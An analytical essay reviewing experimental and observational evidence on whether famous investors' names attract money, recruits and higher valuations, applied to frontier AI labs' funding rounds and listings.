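The effect of an investor's name may depend on what else the audience knows. Bapna (2019), in *Complementarity of Signals in Early-Stage Equity Investment Decisions*, randomly varied three signals about technology ventures: certification of the product by experts who were not themselves investing, prominent customers, and "social proof", meaning other people's interest in investing. Compared with investors who saw none of these signals, those who saw both certification and social proof were 65% more likely to express interest, and those who saw both certification and prominent customers were 72% more likely.

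Bapna concludes that these signals are complements, meaning that their joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. Certification and social proof together raised interest by 65%, but that figure includes whatever certification achieved by itself, so it doesn't isolate the value of other investors' support. Social proof also measures how many people are interested more than how eminent they are.

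Still, Bapna's result suggests that an investor's interest matters more when there is independent reason to think the product works. If so, a frontier lab should benefit more from a famous backer than an untested start-up would. But the badge helped later-stage start-ups less, which suggests the opposite. Both findings could hold if a famous name helps most when the product looks good but the business is still in doubt. That would describe an AI lab raising its Series A with an impressive prototype better than one with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

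### Charity donors

Charities can test different ways of raising real money more easily than companies can, and two of their experiments help separate the effect of a large early contribution from that of a famous contributor. Donors are an imperfect guide to investors, though, because they don't expect their money back.

For *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) wrote to 3,000 households to raise funds for an environmental policy centre at the University of Central Florida. They varied the share of the target the campaign had already raised as "seed money". Increasing that share from 10% to 67% raised contributions nearly sixfold, as more households gave and they gave larger sums. A promise to return the money if the campaign missed its target raised contributions by only 20%.

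The seed money result concerns the amount already raised, not the reputation of whoever gave it. The money may have reassured donors that the project would go ahead, much as investors worry less about a start-up that seems sure of its next round. A rich but unknown backer could presumably have the same effect. When a famous fund puts a large sum into a lab and others follow, some of them may be responding to the size of the investment rather than the fund's reputation.

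*How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations to Fund Public Goods?* (Karlan and List, 2012) reports an experiment with TechnoServe, a charity that helps people in poor countries build businesses and farms. In December 2009, TechnoServe wrote to 61,483 people who had given to other charities but never to it. Every letter said that a donor would add $2 for each dollar given. Half of the letters named the donor as the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation, and the other half didn't say who it was.

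Over the next three months, the letters that named the foundation brought in an average of 49 cents each, and the others brought in 34 cents. Naming the foundation raised 44% more money, mainly by increasing the share of people who gave from 0.8% to 1.1%. These figures come from a 2018 revision. A 2014 draft put the increases at 51% for money and 26% for the share of people giving, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

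The effect appeared only among recipients who had previously given to anti-poverty charities that the Gates Foundation had supported. Karlan and List also surveyed 1,000 Americans and found that people who gave to international poverty charities were 15 percentage points more likely than non-donors to know which causes the foundation supports. They infer that the foundation's name signaled quality to people who knew its work. This fits the prediction that an endorser's expertise matters, but people who give to poverty charities differ from other donors in many ways besides their knowledge of the foundation.

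Recipients of the Gates letters were also more likely to give after the first three months (0.7% against 0.5%). Karlan and List take this as further evidence of a quality signal, because they assume that a wish to imitate Bill and Melinda Gates would soon fade. But people who have given once may just be easier to persuade again. In a later abstract, the researchers mention supporting evidence from two other fundraising experiments and a survey experiment, and say they have not ruled out other mechanisms.

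This comes close to measuring the effect of a name directly, because the comparison is with the same money from an anonymous source. But an anonymous donor might put people off, in which case some of the 44% would come from the harm done by anonymity rather than the benefit of a famous name. Karlan and List tried to address this with a second experiment on 52,988 past TechnoServe donors. Letters that mentioned a matching grant from the Gates Foundation raised 28 cents each, compared with 15 cents for letters that mentioned no grant. The grant did attract money, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the name from that of the offer to match donations. It also doesn't show whether an anonymous grant would have raised less than no grant.

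Prominent early gifts don't always attract more money from others. Karlan and List cite an experiment at a university in which a matching grant increased students' donations at first but reduced them afterwards, with no net gain. In another, a matching grant worked on recent supporters of a charity but backfired with people who had stopped giving. Donors in all of these studies mostly gave small sums, and the average gift in response to the Gates letters was about $45. *A Glimpse into the World of High Capacity Givers* (Levin, Levitt and List, 2016), a later study of more than 5,000 wealthy potential donors to a university, found that signals of a programme's quality influenced giving there too. This makes it more plausible that large donors respond to quality signals, but the study did not test the effect of a famous donor's name.

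### Why recruits and experienced investors may differ

Job seekers and first-time investors responded to names, while experienced investors showed little sign of doing so. Chance could explain some of the difference between job seekers and the average investor. The confidence interval runs from about 18% to 42% more clicks for job seekers and from 9% fewer to 22% more for investors, so the two overlap slightly. But for investors with some experience, the upper limit is only about 15%, below the job seekers' lower limit, so chance is less likely to explain that difference.

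Experienced investors probably have better evidence of their own. In the cascade model, followers defer to a renowned investor because the investor judges companies better than they do. Someone who judges companies equally well has no reason to defer, because the two judgements carry equal weight. Most angels in the email experiment had already invested in several start-ups, while few job seekers have had that much practice at judging companies.

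Employees may also benefit from a famous backer in ways that investors don't. Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues point out that future employers may value experience at such a start-up even if it fails. Users who commented on the badges didn't mention this, although several said that good investors made a start-up seem more likely to succeed. An employee also usually has one job at a time, while an angel can invest in a dozen companies and tolerate being wrong about most of them.

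The names also differed in how well known they were. Most of the 23 investors had a badge naming a company as well known as Amazon, Facebook or Airbnb, although a few badges named less famous ones such as Flexport. Some of the emails named Y Combinator, the best-known start-up incubator, but others named firms such as Adventure Capital or Sandbox Industries, which many recipients may not have known. The experienced investors might have responded more to better-known names.

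The funds that lead rounds at frontier labs resemble the experienced angels far more than the beginners. If the pattern carries over, a prestigious investor should have more influence on a lab's recruits, and on the public buying shares in an IPO, than on the next large fund. The strong response to founding teams also suggests that a lab with celebrated founders needs prestigious investors less.

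### From small start-ups to frontier labs

The start-ups in the email experiment each wanted to raise between $500,000 and $2 million. Anthropic's Series H was more than 30,000 times the largest of those sums. Investors in a round that large can question management, study the accounts and negotiate the price. None of these experiments measured how an investor's name affects the share price. No lab would let a researcher choose its lead investor at random, so evidence on billion-dollar rounds has to come from ordinary market data, which has the selection problems that randomization avoids.

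The badge experiment may also overstate how much an investor's name helps a well-known lab recruit. Only 14% of the search results were for start-ups with a top investor, so a badge made a company stand out, but an engineer choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic would see a badge on both.

The experiments are even weaker evidence about moral approval. AngelList's badge advertised a record of backing successful companies, so the response to it can't confirm the claim that safety-minded backers helped Anthropic recruit. The Gates letters are more relevant because their recipients cared about doing good. But those recipients were deciding whether TechnoServe was effective, and hardly anyone thinks it is wrong to help poor farmers, whereas many people think it is wrong to build more powerful AI. A respected investor in a lab might change these people's minds or lose their respect. Researchers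 could test this quite cheaply by telling a random half of survey respondents that a well-known charity owns shares in a lab, then asking all of them how much they trust the lab and how strictly governments should regulate it.

Officials are harder to study because few of them have power over any one lab, and those who do usually already know who its main investors are. They may also protect a lab without thinking better of it, for instance because the state's fund holds its shares. An experiment that measured only their opinion of the lab would miss this.

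## Observational studies of venture, anchor and state investors

Companies with famous backers tend to do well, but this may be because those backers choose stronger companies. Researchers cannot assign investors at random, so they have tried to separate selection from influence by comparing rival offers to the same company, matching similar companies, or comparing firms that narrowly won an award with firms that narrowly lost one.

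Even after accounting for selection, researchers must separate the effect of an investor's name from the effects of the money, advice and contacts that come with it. The effect of the name alone is therefore usually smaller than the total influence these studies try to measure.

### How much of top investors' success is selection

*How Smart Is Smart Money?* (Sørensen, 2007) estimated how much of the success of companies backed by leading venture capitalists comes from the investors' help, as venture capitalists like to say, and how much comes from those investors getting first pick of companies, as entrepreneurs often reply.

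Chicago Booth's *How Smart is Smart Money?* gives figures from an earlier version of the study, which covered 1,666 investments by 75 venture capital firms from 1982 to 1995. If an investor with no experience had picked companies at random, 15.1% of them would have gone public. For an investor with 225 previous investments, the figure was 38.9%. Sørensen attributed 13.8 points of the 23.8-point gap to experienced investors backing better companies and 10 points to their influence. In the published version, selection is almost twice as important as influence.

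The method relies on competition between investors. Suppose a firm with 100 past deals is the most experienced investor in one market but only the tenth most experienced in another. It gets first pick of companies in the first market and has to take what is left in the second, although its abilities are the same in both. If its companies do better where it had first pick, the difference must come from the companies. Once the researcher knows how much the choice of company matters, they can credit the rest of the gap between investors' results to the investors themselves.

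This approach assumes that rival investors affect a company's prospects only by changing who funds it. The assumption would fail if markets with many experienced investors also had better engineers or richer customers. Sørensen's measure of success is also narrow, since a company can do well without going public.

The remaining influence includes coaching, introductions and pressure on managers as well as reputation. If the estimates are right, an experienced investor's name therefore accounts for at most 10 of the 23.8 points, and probably much less.

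### What founders pay for a reputation

Knowledge at Wharton's *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?* describes a start-up that accepted an offer valuing it at $12.5 million even though another fund had offered more. The start-up chose a fund that had done 33 deals in software services, while the higher bidder had done nine. The example comes from a 2004 paper of the same name by David Hsu, a management professor at Wharton.

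Hsu surveyed about 300 start-ups that had applied to an MIT programme in which graduate students worked on business problems for young companies, and nearly half responded. Of the respondents, 51 had received more than one offer for their first professional round, with 148 offers among them. Twenty-nine of the 51 had turned down the highest valuation, and the valuations they gave up totalled $174 million.

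Hsu compared offers made to the same start-up, so the company's quality could not explain differences between the offers. Hsu classed an investor as experienced if it had made more investments in the start-up's industry than the median investor in the sample. An investor's experience roughly tripled the odds that the start-up would accept its offer. In Hsu's simplest model, a founder choosing between one experienced and one inexperienced investor would pick the experienced one about 75% of the time. Experienced investors also paid 10–14% less for their shares.

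Suppose a start-up needs $5 million. An ordinary investor values the company at $20 million before the investment, so the $5 million buys 20% of a company then worth $25 million. A reputable investor applies this 12% discount, values the company at $17.6 million, and gets 22.1% for the same sum. Founders who accept the reputable investor's offer give up 2.1 percentage points more of the company, worth about $530,000 at the ordinary investor's valuation.

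The two investors' money is identical, so whatever else the reputable investor brings must be worth at least $530,000 to these founders, who might have accepted a larger discount. The discount is a useful measure for the replaceability argument because founders with a real choice put a price on the difference between investors.

More than 80% of the start-ups in the survey raised their first professional round between 1998 and 2000, when capital was plentiful and investors were competing hard for deals. Founders still paid extra for experienced investors, so abundant capital doesn't make investors interchangeable, at least for companies of this size.

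Founders were paying for more than an investor's name, since they were also more likely to accept investors whom they rated highly for help with recruiting, customers or investment banks. Hsu acknowledges that the data cannot separate an investor's contacts from its ability to judge companies. Few founders shared their term sheets, so offers with low valuations may have had better terms in other respects that the data don't show. Some founders may also have remembered the investor they chose as more impressive than it seemed at the time, although this would not affect the number of past deals, which Hsu took from a database.

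When Hsu instead measured reputation by how often an investor had raised new funds, founders still favoured reputable investors, but the discount disappeared.

Hsu then repeated the analysis using only the offers that start-ups had accepted, which is all that most researchers can see. Experienced investors now appeared to pay higher prices instead of lower ones, because they were investing in better companies, which were worth more. Selection had reversed the sign of the effect. Someone who sees a famous fund buy into an AI lab at a high valuation therefore can't tell whether the fund's name raised the price or the lab accepted a lower price to get that name.

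### Young companies and well-known partners

If prestigious names reassure people who have little other information, they should matter most for the youngest companies. Stuart, Hoang and Hybels (1999) tested this in *Interorganizational endorsements and the performance of entrepreneurial ventures*, using 301 venture-backed biotechnology firms, 121 of which went public. Biotechnology suits the question because these firms need so much capital that they often go public before they have a product.

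Stuart and colleagues recorded each firm's alliances and shareholders and scored the partners' prominence, using measures that included the partners' patents and position in the industry's alliance network. They looked at how quickly each firm went public and its value when it did. Firms with prominent partners tended to go public sooner and at higher valuations, but mainly when the firms' quality was uncertain.

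Chicago Booth's *Building a Name* illustrates the pattern with two firms in the sample. Invitron was less than three years old when it went public, and the chemical company Monsanto owned shares in it. Cytogen was six years old, and American Cyanamid, a partner with a reputation similar to Monsanto's, owned shares in it. The statistical model predicts that Monsanto's stake would raise Invitron's market value by 91%, while American Cyanamid's would raise Cytogen's by less than 1%.

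The 91% figure is a prediction from the pattern across all the firms, and nobody observed what Invitron would have been worth without Monsanto. Large companies have scientists who can inspect a young firm's research before investing. If they choose well, their partners will be worth more even if outsiders ignore the large company's name. Large drug companies also know how to get a drug through regulation and sell it, which is a good reason for a young firm's value to rise.

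Selection could even produce the age pattern. The less a young firm has shown the public, the more an expert partner can learn in private, and the more its choice will predict about how the firm does. But other investors who see the stake can also infer that the firm is promising, and then the partner's name does have an effect. It is hard to tell whether they paid more because of the partner or because they had found the same good science themselves.

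*The Valuation of Biotech IPOs*, a study of firms that went public in the 1990s, supports the second explanation. Products and intellectual property were overwhelmingly important to these firms' valuations, while venture backing and underwriter quality were irrelevant. This doesn't directly contradict the result for Monsanto and other corporate partners, which are a different kind of endorser, but it suggests that some apparent effects of an endorser's name disappear when a researcher measures the science properly.

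Wilde (2026), an undergraduate thesis at Claremont McKenna College, covers 1,000 American technology companies founded between 2008 and 2016 and later acquired. Companies whose lead investor was on the 2016 Midas List, the Forbes ranking of venture capitalists, took about as long to find a buyer as companies with mid-tier backers. After adjusting for the total money each company had raised, Wilde found that those with a Midas List lead investor were acquired seven to twelve months sooner. The difference was largest where buyers had the least independent information about the company, as certification theory predicts.

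The adjustment is questionable, though. Top investors supplied about four times as much money as the others, and Wilde argues that this money let companies wait longer before selling, which hid the benefit of the name. But a famous backer is part of the reason a company can raise so much. A company that raised just as much with a lesser-known backer may be unusual in other ways, such as having a business that needs a lot of cash.

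The ranking is also a problem because it dates from 2016 and rewards past success, so an investor could have earned a place on it through early sales of companies in the sample. Wilde also left out companies that failed or stayed independent, so the thesis cannot show whether having a top investor made a sale more likely. I would most trust the simplest finding, that there was almost no difference without adjustments.

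### Venture backing at a public offering

When a company goes public, it usually sells its shares for less than they trade for later that day. If it sells a share for $10 and the share closes at $11, the company has raised $1 less than it could have. Buyers demand this discount partly because insiders know more about the company than they do, so the discount should be smaller when someone credible vouches for the company.

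Megginson and Weiss tested their theory of venture capitalist certification on 320 venture-backed companies that went public between 1983 and 1987. They paired each with a company in the same industry that had no venture backing and whose offering was as close as possible in size. Shares in the venture-backed companies rose 7.1% on average on the first day, compared with 11.9% for the others. Underwriters charged the venture-backed companies 7.4% of the offer price and the others 8.2%. For every $100 that the shares were worth at the end of the first day, the venture-backed companies had received $84 after expenses and the others $80.

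A benefit of four dollars in a hundred is modest, and most companies probably got less. The median first-day gain was 2.5% with venture backing and 3.6% without it, so a few large gains account for much of the difference in the averages.

The result depends on the comparison group. When Megginson and Weiss used 991 offerings without venture backing from all industries, these gained 7.6% on average on the first day, and the difference from venture-backed companies was no longer significant. They argue that this comparison is misleading because about half of the 991 were in industries where venture capitalists did not invest. This is reasonable, and they got results similar to their main ones when they used every suitable company in the same industries as the venture-backed companies.

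Matching still leaves differences that a researcher can't see. Megginson and Weiss say in a footnote that they don't know whether venture capitalists had turned down the companies without venture backing or those companies had never needed it. If many had been turned down, the venture capitalists may have been right about them, and buyers may have noticed the same faults in the prospectus.

From the 1990s on, venture-backed companies had larger first-day gains than others, according to *Venture Capital Backing, Investor Attention, and Initial Public Offerings* (Chemmanur, Krishnan and Yu, 2016). Megginson and Weiss had found the opposite for the 1980s.

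Ljungqvist argues in *IPO underpricing, wealth losses and the curious role of venture capitalists* that first-day gains are the wrong measure. A founder who sells half the company loses far more from a low price than one who sells a twentieth, and so has more reason to prevent underpricing. Founders with and without venture backing may differ in how much they have at stake. Ljungqvist instead measured the wealth founders lost, using data from the 1980s and 1990s, and found that venture backing made no difference to those losses.

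Chemmanur and colleagues defend a weaker version of certification, in which venture backing may persuade buyers that a company is better and therefore worth more, even if it doesn't reduce their uncertainty enough to shrink the first-day gain. They also propose that venture backing works by attracting attention, because big institutions cannot study every offering and are more likely to look at one from a venture capitalist who has made them money before. They measured attention by press coverage before the offering, and found that venture-backed companies got more of it and that this led to higher valuations.

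To separate the effect of venture backing from the selection of better companies, Chemmanur and colleagues use variation in venture funding that comes from university endowment returns. Endowments that earn high returns tend to put more money into venture funds, often close to home, and those funds tend to invest in nearby companies. A company in a state with many such institutions is therefore more likely to get venture money after a good decade for endowments, for reasons unrelated to its own quality. The estimate could still be wrong if states with many venture fund investors also produce better companies in the decades when endowments do well. A boom in technology shares could easily cause both the high returns and the better companies.

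A renowned backer may bring a little-known start-up to an institution's attention, but fund managers already know about OpenAI. If venture backing helps mostly by attracting attention, rather than by certifying quality, little of that benefit will carry over to the largest labs.

These results mostly come from comparing companies with and without venture capitalists, but a frontier lab is more likely to be choosing between more and less famous investors. Chemmanur and colleagues extend their argument to that choice, predicting that institutions will pay more attention to an offering if the venture capitalist behind it has a high reputation.

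### Cornerstone investors in Hong Kong

Public offerings with cornerstone investors are a better test of certification in one respect, because these investors vouch for the shares publicly and at a known price. In Hong Kong, the prospectus lists their names and how much they will buy before other investors can apply. They also promise to keep the shares, usually for at least six months. Paul McGuinness, a finance professor at CUHK Business School, thinks larger allocations and longer commitments should make the endorsement stronger (CUHK Business School, 2015). A long commitment works like the bond in Megginson and Weiss's theory.

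McGuinness studied companies that listed in Hong Kong between 2005 and 2009, when nearly a third of those on the main board had cornerstone investors. According to CUHK Business School's *Boosting Investor Confidence*, the companies with cornerstone investors had higher valuations relative to their assets and stronger profits after listing. Both the signal from their investment and the profits seemed stronger when the investors had agreed to hold their shares for longer.

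The stronger profits count against the claim that the cornerstone investors' reputations alone raised the valuations. A cornerstone's reputation can raise a share price, but it is much less likely to raise a manufacturer's earnings. Cornerstones probably chose companies with good prospects. If so, buyers were right to treat their presence as a reliable signal, but much of the higher valuation reflected the companies' real quality.

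McGuinness (2019), in *The role of governance and bank funding*, found that a company's finances and governance before the offering were closely related to whether it attracted cornerstone investors, which confirms that selection takes place. Anyone comparing the valuations of companies with and without cornerstones has to adjust for these differences, and for whatever else the cornerstones learned in private meetings.

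Cornerstones can also move the price without persuading anyone. Caixin's *'Cornerstone' Buyers Both a Boon, Bane for Hong Kong IPOs* (2016) reports concerns that they distort prices and make the shares harder to trade. If they hold a large part of the offering and cannot sell, other buyers must compete for what remains. South China Morning Post's *Chinese cornerstone investors are new pillars of Hong Kong IPOs* puts their average share in one year at about 27.5%, the highest since at least 2014. In the Chinese biotechnology company Laekna's IPO, two state-linked firms bought three quarters of the shares on offer. The price after such an offering may reflect very little of what independent investors thought.

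A better test would compare cornerstone investors that bought similar amounts on similar terms but had different reputations. If reputation matters, a respected pension fund should raise the valuation more than an obscure holding company. Anthropic's offering would need the same comparison, because its cornerstone investors were both famous and very large.

### Grants that bring in private money

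Governments often hope that a small amount of public money will attract a larger amount of private money. In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) examined whether research grants from the US Department of Energy have this effect, and if so, why. An official award might certify that a company's technology is promising, or the money might let the company find out whether the technology works.

The grants come from a two-stage programme for small businesses. Phase 1 provides about $150,000 for early testing, and Phase 2 about $1 million for later demonstrations. Department of Energy (2019), a report on the same programme, uses applications and rankings from 1995 to 2013.

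Officials rank the applicants in each competition and fund those at the top. If there are three awards, the companies ranked third and fourth may be almost equally good, but only one of them gets a grant. Howell compared companies just above the cutoff with companies just below it, so differences in quality should explain very little of the difference in their later outcomes. This method, known as regression discontinuity, handles selection better than any of the matching studies.

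*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), an earlier draft of the published paper, reports that a Phase 1 grant raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. The published paper also reports that an award roughly doubled the chance. Patents and revenue increased too, and the effects were larger for companies that had more trouble raising money.

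The grant gave companies both money and an official endorsement, so comparing companies on either side of the line can't separate the two effects. The badge experiment on AngelList, by contrast, varied what people knew about a company without giving it money. Howell used other evidence and concluded that certification was probably not the explanation. Companies seem to have used the money to build and test prototypes, and investors responded to the results.

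Winning a Phase 2 grant made no measurable difference to venture funding, which is some evidence that investors did not treat awards as a mark of quality. However, NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's own summary, reports that almost 40% of Phase 1 winners never applied for Phase 2. Howell found signs that weaker companies were more likely to apply. Investors may therefore have had good reason not to be impressed by a Phase 2 award, even if they trusted the officials who made it.

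Phase 1 grants also had larger effects on younger companies and first-time winners. Both explanations predict this, because a young company is both short of cash for a prototype and hard to judge.

I find Howell's conclusion more likely than not, but it applies to an unusual endorser. Venture capitalists may doubt that energy officials are good at spotting profitable companies. If so, they would ignore the officials' opinion but pay close attention to Sequoia's.

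Howell found that public grants caused private investment to follow, but the name on the grant seems to have had little to do with it. Crowding-in after a funding round is therefore not enough to establish a name effect, even when a researcher has ruled out selection.

The result also bears on the money term, because it shows that capital for these companies was less abundant than the replaceability argument assumes. If other investors had been ready to replace a $150,000 grant, narrowly missing one would have made little difference, but it made a large one. A young AI lab without famous founders might be in a similar position, but a lab that investors are competing to fund is not.

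### Share prices when a state fund buys

Other investors do not always welcome a large, prestigious shareholder. *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015) compared 1,018 purchases of shares in listed companies by sovereign wealth funds between 1980 and 2012 with 5,975 purchases by private financial investors in the same countries and period.

On average, companies' share prices rose more around the announcement of a purchase than the market's movements would predict. This excess, called the abnormal return, averaged 0.84% when a sovereign fund bought and 4.82% when a private investor did.

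Most of the gap of nearly four percentage points comes from selection. Sovereign funds buy into larger and more profitable companies, where a new shareholder has less room to improve things, and they usually buy smaller stakes. Differences between the target companies account for about four fifths of the gap. After adjusting for the companies and the deals, Bortolotti and colleagues still found a discount of 1.31 percentage points, which they value at more than $60 million for the average purchase. (Four fifths of the gap and the remaining discount add up to more than the whole, which implies that differences in the deals worked slightly in the sovereign funds' favour.)

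They considered three possible effects of state ownership. Sovereign funds are patient and have no depositors or pensioners to pay, so they might supervise managers unusually well. The funds might also push companies to serve political goals, or they might avoid controversy by leaving bad managers alone. The discount counts against the first possibility. It was larger when funds under strict government control bought large stakes, and when a fund took a seat on the board. This pattern suggests political interference more than passivity.

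It also mattered which state invested. According to a 2015 news release from the University at Buffalo, where Fotak works, investments by Norway's government fund had no negative effects. In *Taming Leviathan*, Bortolotti, Fotak and Loss later found a larger discount for funds from non-democratic countries and for investments in a fund's own country.

Companies that sold shares to sovereign funds also did worse over the next three years than those that sold to private investors, with lower returns on assets and slower sales growth. Selection may again explain some of this, because a company that is unusually profitable when a fund buys in is more likely to become less profitable afterward, whoever owns it. Bortolotti and colleagues adjust for such differences, but they can't adjust for problems that only the sellers knew about.

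A share price reaction reflects everything shareholders expect from a new owner, including its money, votes and name. Any protection they expected from a state owner should therefore have raised the price. On average, they must have expected little protection, or expected interference to lower the company's value by more than protection raised it. The larger discount at home supports this, since a government has the most power to protect companies in its own country.

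These companies were also publicly listed, whereas an AI lab's private round has no market price that could react. Still, the discount is a reason to be careful about calling an investor "prestigious". A sovereign fund may reassure a lab's other investors that cash will keep coming but make the lab's employees or home government uneasy.

### Agreement with the experiments

The badge experiment and the biotechnology study both found that prestigious names matter more for young companies. The studies have different weaknesses, and it is hard to think of one error that would produce this pattern in both, so the pattern deserves more trust than the size of either estimate.

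Hsu's finding that founders pay for an investor's reputation seems harder to reconcile with the email experiment, in which experienced angel investors hardly reacted to the names of a start-up's backers. The founders may be paying for advice and introductions, or for help attracting recruits, who did respond to names. The angels were also only sorting through email, whereas Hsu's founders were choosing between final offers.

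Howell's grants and the fundraising letters from Florida both show that early money can attract later money without a famous name. Howell's result is more relevant to AI labs because the later money came from professional investors.

Selection could explain most of the higher valuations of companies with cornerstone investors, and much of the apparent benefit of prominent partners to biotechnology firms. It is a less plausible explanation for Hsu's discount, because Hsu compared competing offers to each start-up. The same method would suit AI labs. A lab offered several times more money than it needs must turn some investors away, and its records would show whether it accepted a lower price from the more respected ones. Labs have little reason to publish those records, but their former finance staff could answer the survey that Hsu sent to start-ups.

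## Valuations, deal announcements and later funding at AI labs

Frontier labs announce who invested in them and at what valuation, but nobody can see how a round would have gone without its best-known investor. The only market evidence is that money has followed after well-known investors appeared, and how share prices moved on the days of announcements.

### How one purchase reprices a company

Suppose a lab has 100 million shares and last sold some at $10 each, so its valuation is $1 billion. A respected fund now leads a new round and buys 5 million new shares at $20 each. The fund has paid $100 million for less than 5% of the lab, but the valuation is now $2.1 billion (105 million shares at $20 each). The earlier shareholders' stakes have doubled in value on paper.

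The new price matters when the lab next needs money. Raising $210 million at $20 a share would give the new investors 9% of the company, compared with 17% at $10 a share. Negotiations don't have to start at $20, but existing shareholders will resist a lower price because they would have to write down their holdings.

Multiplying the latest share price by the number of shares can overstate what a company is worth. Peterson (2026) points out in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* that investors in private rounds often buy preferred shares, which may carry protections that other shares lack. If a fund pays $20 for a share that includes a right to be repaid first, an ordinary share is worth less than $20.

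Even well-informed parties disagree about these values. Amazon owns Anthropic convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon valued the notes at $146.2 billion before Anthropic's stock market listing, while Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion.

Forecasts also leave an AI lab's value uncertain. Peterson calculated how much revenue Anthropic would need in ten years to justify its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. If investors require a 15% annual return and the company eventually keeps 25% of its revenue as cash, it needs $1.47 trillion a year. If they require 10% and it keeps 40%, it needs $386 billion. Because reasonable assumptions give such different answers, it is tempting to use the price the last investor paid as a guide.

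In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, a polemic against the labs' business model, Grogan (2026) argues that cloud companies exploited later investors' reliance on earlier valuations. In Grogan's account, a cloud company declares a high valuation when it invests, later investors treat that figure as a floor, and the lab spends the money renting that company's computers.

Anthropic's recent rounds fit this account poorly, because cloud companies did not lead them. According to Anthropic (2025), the investment firm ICONIQ led the Series F with Fidelity and Lightspeed. GIC led the Series G. The table uses Peterson's figures for the private rounds. For the listing, it uses the widest count of Anthropic's shares, including those that employees and noteholders can still claim.

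| Anthropic's sale of shares | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series F, September 2025 | $183 billion | over $5 billion | about 37 |
| Series G, February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| Series H, May 2026 | $965 billion | over $47 billion | about 21 |
| Listing, November 2026 | $1.51 trillion | about $81 billion | 19 |

The valuation rose about eightfold while revenue rose about sixteenfold, so the ratio in the last column halved. If famous investors had been raising the price faster than the business grew, the ratio should have risen. This is only weak evidence against a name effect, because investors usually pay a lower multiple as a company gets bigger, and the ratio might have fallen further without famous backers.

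The later lead investors also had better information than a follower in a cascade would. GIC and Altimeter both bought shares in the Series F before leading later rounds, so they had months to watch the company as shareholders. Already owning shares gave them less reason to copy anyone, but it also gave them an interest in a high price. In the example above, a fund that already owned 10 million shares would gain $100 million on paper when the price doubled, as much as it was spending.

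The headline size of a round can also exaggerate how much other money its lead investors attracted. Anthropic says its $65 billion Series H included $15 billion that large cloud companies had promised earlier, $5 billion of it from Amazon. The four firms that led the round can't have attracted that money.

The price set in a lab's last funding round also does little to support its valuation when sentiment turns. In October, OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. By early December it had lowered its target valuation to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

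### Share prices after investments and deals

Event studies, such as those of purchases by sovereign wealth funds, measure abnormal returns after news. *Do OpenAI's Activities Affect Big Tech?* (Terada, 2025) applies this method to five large American technology companies. Microsoft's share price did not react significantly to its investments in OpenAI, including a $1 billion deal and a later multi-billion-dollar one. Terada suggests that shareholders thought the expected benefits roughly matched the cost.

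Another explanation is that the investments were too small to noticeably move Microsoft's share price. The company was worth about $1 trillion when it made the first one in 2019. If its $1 billion stake had doubled in value overnight, Microsoft's shares should have gained 0.1%, well within an ordinary day's movement.

The study also measures the wrong company to test for certification. Microsoft's share price reflects the deal's effect on Microsoft, and OpenAI had no share price. Microsoft's name could have helped OpenAI a great deal without moving Microsoft's shares at all.

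Terada did find significant gains when Microsoft built OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine and Edge browser, and when Apple built it into the iPhone's software. Shareholders seem to have cared more about products than about stakes in AI labs.

Other studies also find that lab news moves share prices. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 frontier model releases. Over six trading days from each release, companies whose shares usually move with AI outperformed the least exposed companies by 1.7 percentage points on average, or 0.9 after adjusting for other common influences on share prices. *OpenAI's technological announcements* (Chou, Chen and He) found that AI-related shares in Taiwan beat those of matched companies after OpenAI's announcements, by a margin that grew over longer periods.

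The sharpest share-price movements followed large supply deals. Oracle's shares jumped in September 2025 on news of very large cloud contracts, including one with OpenAI, and AMD's jumped in October when it agreed to supply OpenAI with chips. In these cases the lab's partner gained value, whereas certification by an investor would be expected to raise the value of the lab. By then, OpenAI may have been giving its partners more prestige than it gained from them.

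A supply contract brings revenue as well as a famous customer's name, so we can't use the jumps to measure the value of OpenAI's name. The name probably did affect whether shareholders believed the revenue would arrive. Peterson cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more than it took in between 2026 and 2030. A contract with OpenAI is therefore worth much only if others keep funding the company.

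Other news also came out on those days. Oracle had just published its quarterly results, and AMD's announcement coincided with an OpenAI developer event that investors were already watching. Advisor Perspectives (2025) quoted the portfolio strategist Tim Ghriskey, who expected any information about OpenAI's plans or products to "help investors assess the landscape".

A market price for the lab itself would better measure an investor's effect on it. Before Anthropic listed, traders could buy futures linked to its value and OpenAI's. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that Anthropic's futures fell by 1.8% and OpenAI's by 5.0% around the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. It adds that the share prices of Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft are a poor guide to the value of the labs these companies have invested in, because the stakes are a small part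 of much larger businesses. A researcher could use the futures to measure how a lab's value changed in the hour after a famous investor's name became public, which would leave less time for other news to affect the price.

### Nvidia's $100 billion plan for OpenAI

In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia-based computing systems, starting in the second half of 2026. Analysts at Wedbush Securities expected the partnership to reduce OpenAI's credit risk and so make its funding cheaper (Estrada, 2025, *Nvidia and OpenAI partnership is a catalyst for enterprise AI growth*).

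That would be a form of crowding-in, since Nvidia's involvement would lead lenders to offer better terms. But the effect the analysts describe depends more on Nvidia's wealth than on its prestige, because lenders worry less about a borrower with a rich backer even if they have never heard of the backer.

A letter of intent also leaves both sides free to walk away. In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's model of financing risk, an unenforceable promise protects a company only if others believe it. By early 2026, Nvidia's plan to invest in OpenAI had stalled. If OpenAI's other funders had been relying on that plan, they should then have become more cautious.

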